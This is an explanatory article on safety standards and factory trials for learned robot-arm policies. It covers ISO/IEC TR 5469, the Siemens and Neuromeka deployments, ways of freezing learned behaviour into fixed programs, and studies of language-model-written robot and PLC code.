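ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original edition of TR 5469, acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It is a technical report, so it offers information and possible methods but sets no requirements. Its example classification scheme starts with where the AI is used.

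| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the peg cell |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety-related system | A network that recognises a hand and triggers a stop |
| B | Used only to develop such a system | A tool that helps an engineer design the stop |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A policy that often drives the arm into its speed limit |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A network that sorts photographs of finished parts |

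The scheme also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody knew of sufficient methods when ISO and IEC published the report. Under TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III. The scheme allows learning during operation only at level D. At levels A to C, a model can learn only during development, so its weights must at least be frozen during operation.

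A learned result can reach Class I if engineers analyse what the model has learned, verify it and apply the existing standards to the result. TR 5469 mentions that a person may extract knowledge from a model and rewrite it as traditional software (an extracted program). It describes extracting understandable knowledge as generally harder than keeping the model and building confidence from its data, training process and tests.

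A stricter document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says the project exists because the general safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on similar subjects.

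ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, is a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to its project page. NVIDIA, which says it convenes the work on TS 22440, still called it an "emerging standard" in June. Until its requirements are final, an integrator who wants AI inside a safety function can draw on TR 5469's suggestions but has to persuade an assessor case by case.

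### Certified limits around a learned policy

A learned policy that inserts pegs does not have to be a safety function. ISO/IEC define a safety function as one intended to reach or maintain a safe state for a specific hazardous event, and inserting a peg is not meant to do that. PL d applies only to functions such as the speed limit and the protective stop, which can override a learned policy just as they override a fixed program. The safety evidence has to cover those functions, so nobody has to run the policy for 3 million hours.

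ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robot arms, does not require the manufacturer to know what task a customer will give the arm. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm had been certified to this standard and to ISO 13849-1, with 47 safety functions, all at performance level d (PL d). NVIDIA sells a system that can run AI software in one partition of a computer and safety-critical functions in another.

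This is correct about PL d, and it answers Omron's objection. But the integrator has to assess the whole application, including several hazards that a general speed or force limit does not control.

The contact measurements are one example. A learned policy has no known path from which to pick test points, so the integrator has to find the worst contact the limits allow, with the arm in its heaviest posture, at full permitted speed and over the hardest surface within reach. This is possible, but a cell that passes will often be slow.

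The risk of trapping a person's hand can make a learned policy much slower than a fixed program. Suppose the 12 kg robot from the earlier table travels 1 m in each cycle, and only the last 10 cm is close enough to the fixture to trap a hand. A fixed program can cover the first 90 cm at 0.58 m/s, the limit for hitting a chest that is free to move, and the rest at 0.15 m/s, the limit for a trapped hand. Ignoring acceleration, this takes about 2.2 seconds. If a learned policy might bring the gripper down on a hard surface anywhere, the integrator has to apply the 0.15 m/s limit throughout, and the same metre takes 6.7 seconds. A certified function that allowed higher speeds only in safe regions could recover much of this time, but somebody would have to define the regions.

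Sharp tools are harder to deal with because a force limit doesn't account for contact area. A force of 140 N produces a pressure of about 0.2 N/mm² when spread over 600 mm² of padded gripper, but about 23 N/mm² through a screwdriver tip of 6 mm². A fixed program can keep the blade pointing down at the bench whenever it moves. A learned policy might not do so after an unfamiliar image, even if the blade always pointed down in the recordings used for training. The integrator would need a certified limit on the tool's angle, a cover for the blade, or evidence that the policy will keep the blade pointing down.

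A dropped part can hurt someone even when the arm is standing still. In tests by Suh and colleagues, a black wrist-camera image after the gripper had closed caused π0.5 to drop the object in 4.0% of attempts and GR00T in 6.7%. Without readings of the arm's position and gripper, the rates rose to 28.7% and 42.7%. A small plastic peg would do no harm, but a 2 kg casting that falls 1 m hits a person's foot at about 4.4 m/s. Limits on the arm's speed or contact force don't prevent such a drop, because the policy commands the gripper to open.

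The policy also affects how often the safety functions have to act. A well-written program may never reach the monitored speed limit in normal production. If a policy reaches it several times a shift, a fault in the speed monitoring is more likely to coincide with a moment when somebody needs it. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C. A learned task policy therefore seems to belong at level C, even though it contains no safety function, unless the integrator can show that it doesn't change that demand.

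The argument from certified limits works best for a light, rounded part, a blunt gripper and a job the arm can do slowly. Such a cell could run a learned policy today if the rest of the assessment supports it. With a heavy casting or an exposed blade, the integrator has to redesign the tool, add limits that match the hazard or establish something about what the policy will do.

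## What happened when learned policies ran in factories

Figures for how many cobots factories buy are easier to find than figures for how many run a learned policy. Annual cobot installations rose from 11,000 in 2017 to 55,000 in 2022, according to earlier studies that Kube and colleagues cite. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts 542,000 industrial robots of all kinds installed in 2024. That was 2% below the 2022 record, according to its *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025), so the 2022 total was about 553,000. On these figures, about one in ten industrial robots installed in 2022 was a cobot.

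These totals count arms regardless of the software that moves them, so they don't show how many cobots run a learned policy. "Rarely" is therefore a judgement from indirect evidence. IFR's *top 5 global robotics trends 2026* reports that robots that use AI to work independently are becoming more common. But its description of AI is much broader than policies that move an arm, and includes software that predicts breakdowns and plans paths.

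Warehouses are a partial exception. Several companies sell arms that use a neural network to choose where to grip an unfamiliar item. Often the network chooses only the grip position and conventional software plans the motion, which is closer to learned perception than to learned action. A missed grip also usually requires no more than a second attempt.

A missed step on a production line can mean a faulty product. Two trials published in 2026, one by Siemens and one by the South Korean cobot maker Neuromeka, tested learned policies on this kind of work.

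### Packing accessory bags in Erlangen

At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, each product is packed in a cardboard box with a transparent bag that holds a manual and a connector cable. The job is to take one bag from a pile and fit it into the space beside the product, with nothing sticking up, so that the box can close flat. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Siemens team adapted π0.5, one of the VLA models in the camera-fault tests, to this job. The cell had two Universal Robots UR7e arms, a camera on each wrist and another overlooking the work. To reduce variation, the team added lights and kept the box and the bin in fixed positions.

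The team first practised in a laboratory, where it changed the method to suit the policy. A person would shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the space. Both motions were hard to demonstrate consistently by remote control, and repeated shaking is difficult for a model that has no memory of what it has just done. Instead, one arm lifts the bag so that gravity settles the contents, then inserts it. The other arm pushes in anything that sticks out and presses the bag flat. The team recorded about 900 attempts while working this out.

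It then had about two weeks in the factory, where people steered the arms using a virtual-reality headset's tracking and recorded 2,535 episodes, or about 10 hours of data.

| Recordings | Conditions | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Few bags, easy to grip, contents settled on one side | 693 |
| Round 2 | As before, but some bags needed moving before the arm could grip them safely | 199 |
| Round 3 | Dense piles of scrambled bags, as in production | 1,401 |
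| Recoveries | Failed grips, double picks and poor placements | 242 |

After each round, the team retrained the policy on all the data collected so far and tested it. The policy had to succeed in at least 70% of attempts before the next round began. For the final tests, the team filled a bin with 30 bags and gave the policy one minute per bag. Somebody removed the bag after each attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeded. In two of the trials, the bags were fully scrambled.

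The most common error in those two trials was leaving some of the bag's contents on top of the product, which happened in 65% of failed attempts. The policy picked up several bags at once in 23% of failed attempts, did not fully insert the bag in 15%, and gripped it badly or not at all in 15%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some attempts had more than one error.

Zhu and colleagues write that the final success rates "did not meet expectations", but they give no overall rate. Their breakdown of the failures by error type does imply an upper limit. In one trial, two of the error types each occurred in 7.7% of failed attempts, or one in 13. With 30 bags in the bin, there must have been either 13 or 26 failures. The breakdown for the other trial also implies at least 13. The policy therefore succeeded with at most 17 of the 30 bags in each trial, or about 57%.

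The policy had passed the 70% gate twice under easier conditions, so those results poorly predicted its performance on a production pile. More recordings might help, but Zhu and colleagues trace a large share of the failures to cameras that had a poor view of the bag or the box. They also suspect that the recovery data was weak, because operators had steered the arms into bad positions by hand before recording the recovery, and the policy's own mistakes may have looked different. They recommend letting a person take over when the policy fails, much as in DAgger.

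All the listed failures are packing errors. A safety assessor's approval would not have made the cell useful, because a person would still have had to correct more than four boxes in ten.

### Soldering motor cables in Pohang

Neuromeka used learning for much less of the job. A worker on its motor production line in Pohang normally pushes three power cables into holes in a circuit board and solders them. The clearance is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm, the cables bend, and the motors arrive in random positions. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed cobot that took over this station, with a gripper on one arm and an automatic soldering iron on the other.

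A state machine chooses the next step and the next hole, and it plays pre-taught motions wherever the parts are in known positions. It hands control to a neural network only where the position or shape of a part varies.

| Part of the job | What controls it | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Lining up the gripper with a motor | Neural network | 8 minutes |
| Lowering the gripper and closing it | Predefined motion | None |
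| Inserting a cable | Neural network | 20 minutes |
| Bringing the soldering iron to the joint | Neural network | 4 minutes |
| Retrying after a cable jams | Fixed rule and load sensor | None |
| Moving to the next step or hole | State machine | None |

For an insertion, a separate network trained on another 9 minutes of data finds the holes in images from two fixed cameras, and the state machine picks one. The insertion network receives that hole's coordinates, the gripper's position and a small crop of each image around the hole. It returns a short series of movements and the probability that the cable is fully in. When that probability exceeds 95%, the state machine goes on to the next step. If the load sensor under the motor detects too much force, the fixed rule makes the robot pull the cable back 2.5 to 4 mm and try again.

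The insertion network can shift the cable in three directions but cannot tilt it, and its input shows little of the scene apart from the hole. These restrictions help explain why it needed only 185 demonstrations. They also require an engineer to work out the structure of the job before training, which may be harder with a pile of scrambled bags.

The system made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. That time excludes three stoppages, one for a jammed solder feeder and two because the operator forgot to load cables. Of the 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, 322 succeeded. In both failures, the cable first landed on the rim of its hole, bent as the arm kept pushing, and then snapped in. It briefly reached full depth while still vibrating, so the network signaled success and the state machine ended the insertion. The cable then settled only partly in the hole. The operator found both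 faults during routine inspection.

Kim and colleagues call the resulting 99.4% a pass rate on product-level tests, but it is the share of successful operations. Each motor needs three, so if failures are independent, the expected share of good motors is

(322/324)³ ≈ 0.982.

The actual count matches this. Both failures involved a black cable, and each motor has only one, so two of the 108 motors were faulty. At the pace of the trial, an eight-hour shift would produce about 167 motors, of which about three would need repair. Two failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 6.5% of motors, or fewer than one to about 11 per shift.

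Neuromeka was testing its own product on its own line, and all the paper's authors work for the company. It has released much of the software but not the trained weights or the data. In a separate blind test, 50 people chose the two best-looking solder joints from two robot and four human samples, and 78% of their votes went to the robot's joints. The acknowledgements thank Neuromeka's executives and employees for taking part. The production figures are more useful than this vote because the motors went through the same electrical and pulling tests as the rest of the factory's output.

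Kim and colleagues also compared their networks with other methods in 150 trials per task, and their own method succeeded more than 99% of the time on each task. On cable insertion, a version of π0.5 trained on the same small dataset did worse than a conventional program that located the cable and hole in ordinary camera images. The comparison doesn't show how π0.5 would perform with more data, or that conventional automation couldn't do the job. Kim and colleagues accept that more precise industrial 3D cameras might reduce the conventional program's errors, at a higher price.

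### The safety monitor in Pohang

The Pohang cell ran without a fence, and workers came to it every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors. A laser scanner in one corner measured the surroundings in three dimensions. Ten times a second, a neural network used these measurements to estimate which parts of the space around the robot contained a person or another obstacle. The robot stopped if the network detected anything in the work area, and slowed to 70% of its normal speed if the network detected something only in a surrounding zone 0.3 to 0.6 m wide.

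This network is a safety function, but Kim and colleagues describe it as a research prototype and say certification was outside the scope of their work. The arms also had their own collision stop. Still, a customer who copied the cell could not rely on five uneventful hours as evidence that it was safe.

The paper calculates how hard the slowed arm might hit someone. The arm's highest kinetic energy was 0.295 joules, which is below the limits the paper used for a free hand (0.49) and a chest (1.60), but well above the limit for a face (0.11). The main assessment leaves out the face because the arms work at a height of 0.9 to 1.2 m, but a worker who bends down to load cables could foreseeably put their face there. Slowing the arm to 43% instead of 70% would reduce the energy to about the face limit. The calculation covers only blunt contact with a body part that can move away, so a hand trapped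 against the motor seat or a burn from the soldering iron would need a separate assessment.

### A cell in which learning only inspects

The Turkish kitchen-appliance maker Silverline avoids most of these difficulties by leaving the robot's motion to conventional software. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell in which a UR10e arm moves a camera along a programmed path over a cooker hood. A neural network checks the images for defects and marks suspicious areas on a screen, and the operator decides whether to accept the hood.

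Ünal and colleagues compared the network's results with the hoods' known condition and found that it was right about 85% of the time. Most errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it flagged the backlit symbols on the control panel as damage. That success rate would be very poor for an arm that solders cables, but here the operator only has to look again after a false alarm. The time to check one hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the number of operators at the station from three to one. Operators also reported significantly less mental effort.

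The arrangement protects against false alarms better than against missed defects. Ünal and colleagues consider 85% accuracy acceptable because the operator checks every area the network marks, but that check won't reveal a scratch the network missed. To find one, the operator has to keep looking at the rest of the hood, and eye tracking showed that operators looked at the product 82% less often than before. The accuracy figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed defects, so it doesn't indicate how many defective hoods might get through.

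The integrator can measure contacts along the fixed inspection path, and a separate safety controller monitors the speed and handles emergency stops. A mistake by the network does not make the arm press harder or change its route over the hood. Silverline therefore counts as a cobot "with AI" in production, but it does not run a learned policy.

### What developers of robot models report

Two trials cannot represent the whole field. The survey by Kube and colleagues covers 324 models, but it assesses what developers wrote in papers, not how the models performed in a factory.

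The researchers gave the language model GPT-5.1 one paper and one of their 149 criteria at a time, in a new session for each pair. GPT-5.1 had to decide whether the paper showed that the model it described met the criterion, quote the evidence, and answer "no" in unclear cases. This produced 48,276 decisions over more than five days.

An expert independently scored three of the papers, making 447 decisions, and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 96.6% of them. High agreement was easy to reach because the expert answered "no" 416 times, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed on 93%. GPT-5.1 missed about 23% of the criteria that the expert considered met and wrongly accepted about 2% of the others. The scores for individual models may therefore be somewhat low, but the error is too small to turn a poor score into a good one.

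Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 met the most criteria, 18 of 149 (12%). The next four models each met 11%. The table shows how many of the 324 models met at least one criterion in each area.

| Area | Models that met at least one criterion |
|---|---|
| Adaptability and flexibility | 75.6% |
| Benchmarking and evaluation | 75.3% |
| Data requirements and use | 70.7% |
| Robustness and reliability | 17.2% |
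| Cost and integration | 7.1% |
| Interaction with people | 5.2% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% |

The safety figure corresponds to 11 models. On average, models met 0.3% of the safety criteria, and the 50 highest-rated models met 1.9%. One criterion required safety reactions in real time. GPT-5.1 found relevant text in 81% of the papers but judged that only one model met the criterion.

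A model with a low score could still be safe in a properly designed cell, because the survey gave no credit for features a paper didn't mention, and an integrator could add a speed limit or a protective stop separately. The survey's literature search ended in October 2025, so it missed later models. But its results show that most developers concentrate on getting a model to handle more tasks and leave much of the work of deploying it in a factory to others.

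### Safety, reliability, speed and cost

Low adoption could have several causes, and fixing one may not help with the others. The trials give some idea of how much each cause matters, at least for these two jobs.

Safety approval did not decide the outcome in either trial. The Erlangen policy packed too many boxes badly for approval to matter yet, and Neuromeka ran its cell without certifying the monitor. The Pohang data do suggest that a more conventional safeguard might slow production more. Kim and colleagues replayed scanner recordings from the production of ten motors and estimated that their neural monitor added 9% to production time. A simpler rule, which stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table, would have added 23%, or about 37 seconds per motor on a nominal cycle of 159 seconds.

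The two trials differed most in reliability. Repairing Neuromeka's two faulty joints took about 47 seconds each, or 0.5% of the production time. The operator was already inspecting the motors, so the faults needed no extra staff. At Erlangen, somebody would have had to stand by the cell and correct boxes throughout the shift. Even the Pohang process relies on human inspection. Neuromeka later added automatic checks for several kinds of fault, including a rule that the insertion network must indicate success continuously for half a second. In tests with deliberately created faults, the solder check caught only 78% of bad joints.

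The robot's slower speed was not much of an obstacle in this job. Its cycle took 159 seconds, excluding pauses and slowdowns for people, while experienced workers averaged 141 seconds. Dividing the full 5 hours and 10 minutes by 108 motors gives 172 seconds per motor, about 22% slower than the workers. But Kim and colleagues assume that people in Korea work for 50 minutes of each hour and rest for 10. Over eight hours, a worker with those breaks would finish about 170 motors, and the robot about 167 if it kept running without long stoppages. The worker's total would be lower if it included time spent walking and switching between tasks.

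The larger gain comes from what the operator can do while the robot solders. One person previously ran a circuit-board dipping machine, soldered the cables and inspected the motors in turn, which took 319 seconds per motor. Kim and colleagues estimate that with the robot soldering, the three activities could overlap and this stage would take 160 to 176 seconds. Because the stage is only a small part of making a motor, they expect the output of the whole process to rise by about 5%.

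A manufacturer has to weigh that gain against the work of getting the system running, of which collecting the 20 minutes of insertion data is a small part. Neuromeka spent more than a year on development and factory integration, and its engineers went through four approaches to grasping the motor and five to inserting the cable. They tried reinforcement learning on the real robot, but it repeatedly damaged the soldering iron and the cable tips. The company could reuse some of this work for other jobs. It has moved the soldering system to a different robot by keeping the structure of the learned controllers and adjusting the fixed waypoints, and has demonstrated the same approach by brushing sauce onto chicken. Kim and colleagues present both as examples, without production results. A factory with a single soldering station and no robotics engineers would have much less reason to take on the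 work.

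## How a learned task is turned into a fixed robot program

Neuromeka kept neural networks in its production cell and fixed the steps around them. A manufacturer can go further by using learning only to work out how to do a job, then installing an ordinary program to do it. This gives the integrator the finished task that Eder and colleagues found missing when a robot learns on the factory floor.

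### From training to release

The work starts in a simulator or a fenced cell, because a robot that is still learning will try bad actions. In *Learning Skill-based Industrial Robot Tasks with User Priors*, Mayr, Hvarfner and colleagues (2022) had a robot arm learn to move past an engine block, using a substitute object that would not damage the robot. Operators had to step in about 24 times per learning run because of forceful collisions. When the search began from settings that had worked in simulation, the average fell to 4.5.

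Training usually produces several usable behaviours, and an engineer has to choose one. A gentle insertion may fail more often, while a forceful one may scratch the part. The engineer then writes the chosen behaviour as a fixed program and tests it, since the program may lack something the trained version had. The tests should include the worst parts the factory will accept, such as a worn peg or a fixture at the edge of its tolerance.

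The integrator then assesses the whole application in the usual way, measuring contact along the path the program will follow. The engineer then locks the program by restricting who can edit it and storing it with its training settings, a version number and a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Releasing the program means installing that version on the production robot without the learning software. If the checksum on the robot later differs from the approved one, somebody has changed the program, and the tests may no longer apply.

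Published research covers the beginning of this process better than the end. *Skill-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Industrial Robot Tasks* (Mayr, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) describes a six-step pipeline developed at Lund University in Sweden. An operator enters a goal, software plans a sequence of skills, the operator adds the scoring rules, and an algorithm learns in simulation. The operator then compares the results and runs one on the real robot. The pipeline does not include the application assessment or the steps that lock and release the program.

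The fixed form can be a path, an equation, a set of numbers or a set of branches.

| Fixed form | Input | What the factory installs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded path | A hand-guided movement | A list of timed positions | The part has moved, or smoothing has cut a corner |
| Movement primitive | Usually one demonstrated path | An equation with fixed weights and a goal | A small change of goal distorts the path |
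| Tuned skill | A hand-written routine, ranges for its parameters and a score | The same routine with the chosen values | The simulator or the score differs from what the factory needs |
| Behaviour tree or state machine | Demonstrated actions and a library of skills | Steps, conditions and branches | The demonstration did not include a branch the robot needs |

### Recorded paths and movement primitives

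A recorded path is the simplest case. Software stores the arm's position many times a second while a person guides the arm, then smooths out the hand tremor. The robot replays the smoothed path the same way every time, so the integrator can choose measurement points on it as on any programmed path.

Smoothing can change the intended path as well as remove the tremor. For example, a person might move the peg sideways at 100 mm per second, then straight down over the hole at the same speed. If the software replaces each position with the average over a 0.2-second window, the new path misses the corner by about 3.5 mm, and the peg starts to descend before it is over the hole. The path also ends at the same point every time, wherever the hole is.

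A movement primitive keeps the shape of a demonstrated movement but lets the end point change. The most widely used kind is the dynamic movement primitive. Ginesi, Sansonetto and Fiorini (2019), in *Overcoming Some Drawbacks of Dynamic Movement Primitives*, give its equations for one axis:

τv̇ = K(g − x) − Dv + (g − x₀)f(s)

τẋ = v

Here x is the arm's position, v its scaled velocity, x₀ the start and g the goal. K is the stiffness of an imaginary spring that pulls the arm towards the goal, D is damping that prevents overshoot, and τ stretches or compresses the movement in time. With only the spring and the damping, the arm would glide to the goal by a plain route. The last term adds a push that shapes the route:

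f(s) = s · Σwᵢψᵢ(s) / Σψᵢ(s)

The variable s starts at 1 and decays towards 0 as the movement proceeds. Each function ψᵢ is a smooth bump that matters mainly during one part of the movement, and its weight wᵢ sets the strength and direction of the push then. As s approaches 0, the push fades and the spring brings the arm to the goal g. The weights therefore determine the shape of the movement but not where it ends.

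One demonstration is enough to find the weights. In *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026) explain that a computer rearranges the equation to calculate the push the demonstrated path would have needed at each moment. It then uses a form of linear regression with an exact solution to find the weights that best reproduce that push. To freeze the result, an engineer fixes the weights, K, D and τ. A camera may still supply the goal, g, but the same start and goal always give the same planned path.

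The factor g − x₀ can cause trouble because it scales the whole movement along its axis. Suppose the hole is 2 mm above the start in the demonstration, and the person lifts the peg 50 mm to clear a clamp. If a new fixture puts the hole 4 mm above the start, the primitive lifts the peg 100 mm. If the hole and the start are at the same height, the arm does not rise and runs into the clamp. If the hole is 2 mm below the start, the movement is inverted and the primitive directs the arm 50 mm down, perhaps into the bench.

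Ginesi and colleagues describe a later version of the equation that removes this factor from the push. With that version, the peg would rise roughly 50 mm in all these cases, but the movement does not scale when an engineer wants a larger or smaller copy. An integrator who lets a camera set the goal should therefore calculate the paths for the whole range of permitted goals and check them for collisions before choosing where to measure.

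### Tuning a hand-written skill

An engineer may already know what the robot should do and need only good parameter values. The peg-insertion skill used by Mayr and colleagues makes the arm compliant in the vertical direction, presses the peg down, aims for the centre of the hole and adds a circular search motion. The algorithm had to find only three values: the downward force, the search radius and the search speed. These values, each with a plain physical meaning, make up θ, the quantity that training adjusts. In a neural network, θ may contain millions of weights.

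Bayesian optimisation is a way to find such numbers in relatively few trials. After each trial, the algorithm updates a statistical model that predicts the score J(θ) for every setting it has not tried, together with the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far:

θ_next = arg max E[max(0, J(θ) − J_best)]

The method may choose a setting to try because its predicted score is high or because that prediction is uncertain. It needs only the score of each trial, which helps when a routine has many branches and a small change in a number may have no effect or a sudden one. Mayr and colleagues treat the problem as a kind of reinforcement learning, since the score is the total reward from a trial.

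Each attempt received two scores, one for inserting the peg and one for using little force. The algorithm returned about six settings on average, none of which was better than another on both scores, and an operator then had to choose one. The choice matters because in a second task, pushing an object into a corner, some settings were so gentle that the push failed.

Each learning run tried 400 settings in seven simulated variations, for a total of 2,800 attempts. The variations moved the hole at random, with a standard deviation of 7 mm, and started the arm from different positions. Mayr and colleagues then tested the results on a real KUKA iiwa arm, with a hole whose radius was 1.5 mm larger than the peg's. For comparison, six robot operators tuned the same three numbers by hand, which took an average of 39 trials and 32 minutes.

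| Source of the settings | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
| Random choice within the allowed ranges | 41% |
| Six operators | 52.2% |
| Best learned settings | 96% |

The operators also chose 16.6% more force on average, and the learned settings completed their successful insertions 18.1% faster. The comparison somewhat favours learning because it uses the best learned results but the results of all six operators. The hole was also much looser than those in Neuromeka's circuit boards. Still, the operators could stop whenever they were satisfied, and they did little better than chance with a routine that had only three settings.

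A simulator may get friction or the arm's flexibility wrong, so the setting that works best in simulation can fail on the real robot. In the later study, Mayr and colleagues therefore let the algorithm learn on the real arm, and had an expert mark where good values probably lay. With that guidance, the algorithm matched the performance of an unguided search using less than 30% as many trials, and the arm pressed with 47% less force on average while learning to insert the peg. Deliberately misleading guesses generally slowed learning in simulation, although the algorithm recovered quickly from them in the peg task.

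### Trees and state machines learned from demonstrations

When the hard part is the order of the steps, a person can demonstrate the job and software can work out the structure from the demonstration. The result may be a state machine or a behaviour tree. A behaviour tree arranges actions and conditions in branches, which the robot's software checks repeatedly from the top. A "sequence" branch runs its steps in order and fails if any step fails. A "fallback" branch tries an alternative when a step fails, so a tree for inserting the peg might try a straight push, then try a spiral search, then call the operator.

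Behavior trees are often easier to extend than state machines. Mayr, Hvarfner and colleagues compare a behavior tree to function calls, which return control to the code that called them, and a classical state machine to GOTO statements, which jump to another place in the program. An engineer who adds a step to a large state machine may have to check many jumps.

To learn a behavior tree from a demonstration, software has to decide what each movement is relative to. If a person puts a peg in a hole, the destination could be a point on the bench or a point on the fixture. If the fixture is later moved, a robot that learned the point on the bench will try to insert the peg where the hole used to be. *Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration* (Gustavsson, Iovino and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that infers the frame of reference for each action,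 then uses a planner to build the tree from the demonstrated sequence.

A successful demonstration gives few examples of how to recover from a failure. *A Framework for Learning Behavior Trees in Collaborative Robotic Applications*, by Iovino, Styrud and colleagues (2023), combines demonstrations with genetic programming, a method that makes many altered copies of a program and keeps the ones that score best. The behavior tree evolves entirely in simulation before the engineers transfer it to a real cobot.

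*CoBT* (Jain, Long and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of about 93% over seven manipulation tasks, with one demonstration per task and an average programming time of 7.5 seconds. Roughly one failure in 14 attempts would be too many for most unattended production, but an engineer can read the behavior tree, find the branch that failed and add a condition without collecting more data.

### The peg program

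Tuning suits the peg job best, because the spiral routine already exists. Suppose an optimiser has run a few hundred trials in a fenced cell with real pegs and fixtures, and the engineer has chosen a search radius of 1.5 mm, a contact force of 6 newtons and a time limit of 9 seconds. All the figures are illustrative. The resulting program might look like this:

```
insert_peg, version 1.0
 1  RADIUS = 1.5 mm                   # learned, then fixed
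 2  FORCE = 6 N                       # learned, then fixed
 3  TIME_LIMIT = 9 s                  # learned, then fixed
 4  PITCH = 0.3 mm, SPEED = 4 mm/s    # chosen by the engineer
 5  move to a point 5 mm above the hole
 6  lower at SPEED until force = FORCE or depth = 10 mm
 7  start timer
 8  while depth < 10 mm:
 9      if radius > RADIUS or timer > TIME_LIMIT: lift, stop, call operator
10      if depth < 1 mm: continue the spiral, pressing with FORCE
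11      otherwise: press straight down with FORCE
12  open gripper
```

The peg has 0.2 mm of clearance all round, so it drops in if its centre comes within 0.2 mm of the hole's centre. A spiral search with turns 0.3 mm apart should not miss the hole, because points between turns are at most about 0.15 mm from the path. With a radius of 1.5 mm, the full spiral is about π × 1.5²/0.3, or 24 mm, long. It takes 6 seconds, which leaves 3 seconds to push the peg fully in. A radius of 3 mm would allow for a less accurate fixture, but the search would take four times as long.

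| Lines | What an assessor can read | What the program leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | The search stays within about 1.5 mm of a known point | Whether that covers the real variation in the fixture |
| 2, 10, 11 | The arm presses with 6 N while it searches and inserts | How hard it would hit a hand on the way there |
| 3, 9 | If the search fails, the robot lifts the peg and stops | Whether the operator can clear the fault safely |
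| 5 | Where the approach ends | Its speed and route |

The searching speed is far below the 0.15 m/s calculated earlier for a trapped hand, but line 5 needs more attention because the arm slows down only for the last 5 mm. A finger resting on the fixture is thicker than that, so the peg would hit it during the faster approach. The integrator has to set a speed for the end of that approach and then measure the contact there. The certified limits stay active in case the program is wrong.

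An engineer can also find a mistake by reading the program. If somebody has removed the fixture, line 6 lowers the peg 15 mm through empty air, to 10 mm below where the rim of the hole should be. The program then skips the search, because the depth is already 10 mm, and line 12 drops the peg, which would be dangerous if it were a heavy casting. A sensor that confirms the fixture is present would prevent this. With a neural network, an engineer would probably find the same fault only by thinking to test the cell without a fixture.

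The program doesn't include the reason for the value 1.5 mm, so if the company later buys fixtures with looser tolerances, an engineer needs the training record to know which fixtures were used in training. Extracting such a program from a neural network is harder than copying three numbers, because the engineer must also show that the program behaves like the network.

### Code written by a language model

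A language model can write the routine from a plain description. In *Code as Policies* (2022), an early example, Jacky Liang and colleagues had a language model turn instructions into executable robot code. For a factory, the model would write the code in advance, and an engineer would then review, test and lock it. The model has not learned from trials with the factory's peg, so the force and radius in its code are guesses until somebody tunes them.

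Industrial robot languages are difficult for language models because companies publish little code written in them. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's robots. Without help, it produced five programs that looked complete, but only one passed a check of its content. Some of the others used instructions that do not exist. The researchers then gave the model access to ABB's manual and 106 working examples from a vehicle manufacturer. All 21 programs it wrote with that help had a valid structure, but a review of ten programs from the full system flagged four for faults including excessive speed and unsafe motions.

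Some faults appeared only when a program ran in ABB's simulator. One program released boxes 40 mm above the top of a 100 mm box, then used the same height for a 200 mm box. This put the release point 60 mm inside the taller box, and the suction cup did not let go. Every instruction in the program was valid, and the arm could reach every position. The software detected the failure from the simulated box's position and corrected the height. People had prepared the simulated cell and its tools beforehand. The researchers did not validate any connection to a safety controller.

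Language models can also write code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that coordinate grippers, conveyors and robots. A PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 301 PLC tasks, using four code-generation methods. About 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote code directly, the success rate fell from 87% on tasks whose reference solution was at most 20 lines long to 49% on tasks where it was longer than 80 lines.

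In the same study, 98 of 157 incorrect programs had the right outputs at the end of the test but wrong ones earlier, so checking only the final outputs would have missed these faults. On a real machine, an output that is wrong for one cycle might open a gripper, so a test has to check every cycle.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to a simulated plant, where a command to close a gripper took time to have an effect. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 did best on the hard tasks, in which independent jobs share equipment. It completed 25% of the hard cases and 84% of the easy ones. The models had one attempt, without tools or feedback, but four methods that checked and revised the code did not consistently improve the results.

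One of those methods generated both a program for handing over a workpiece and the properties for checking it. The program waited for the receiving device to confirm receipt before letting go. In the plant, the robot had to let go first, so the program waited forever. The check missed the error because the properties were based on the same wrong assumption. A reviewer who relies on tests written by the model that wrote the code can miss such an error for the same reason.

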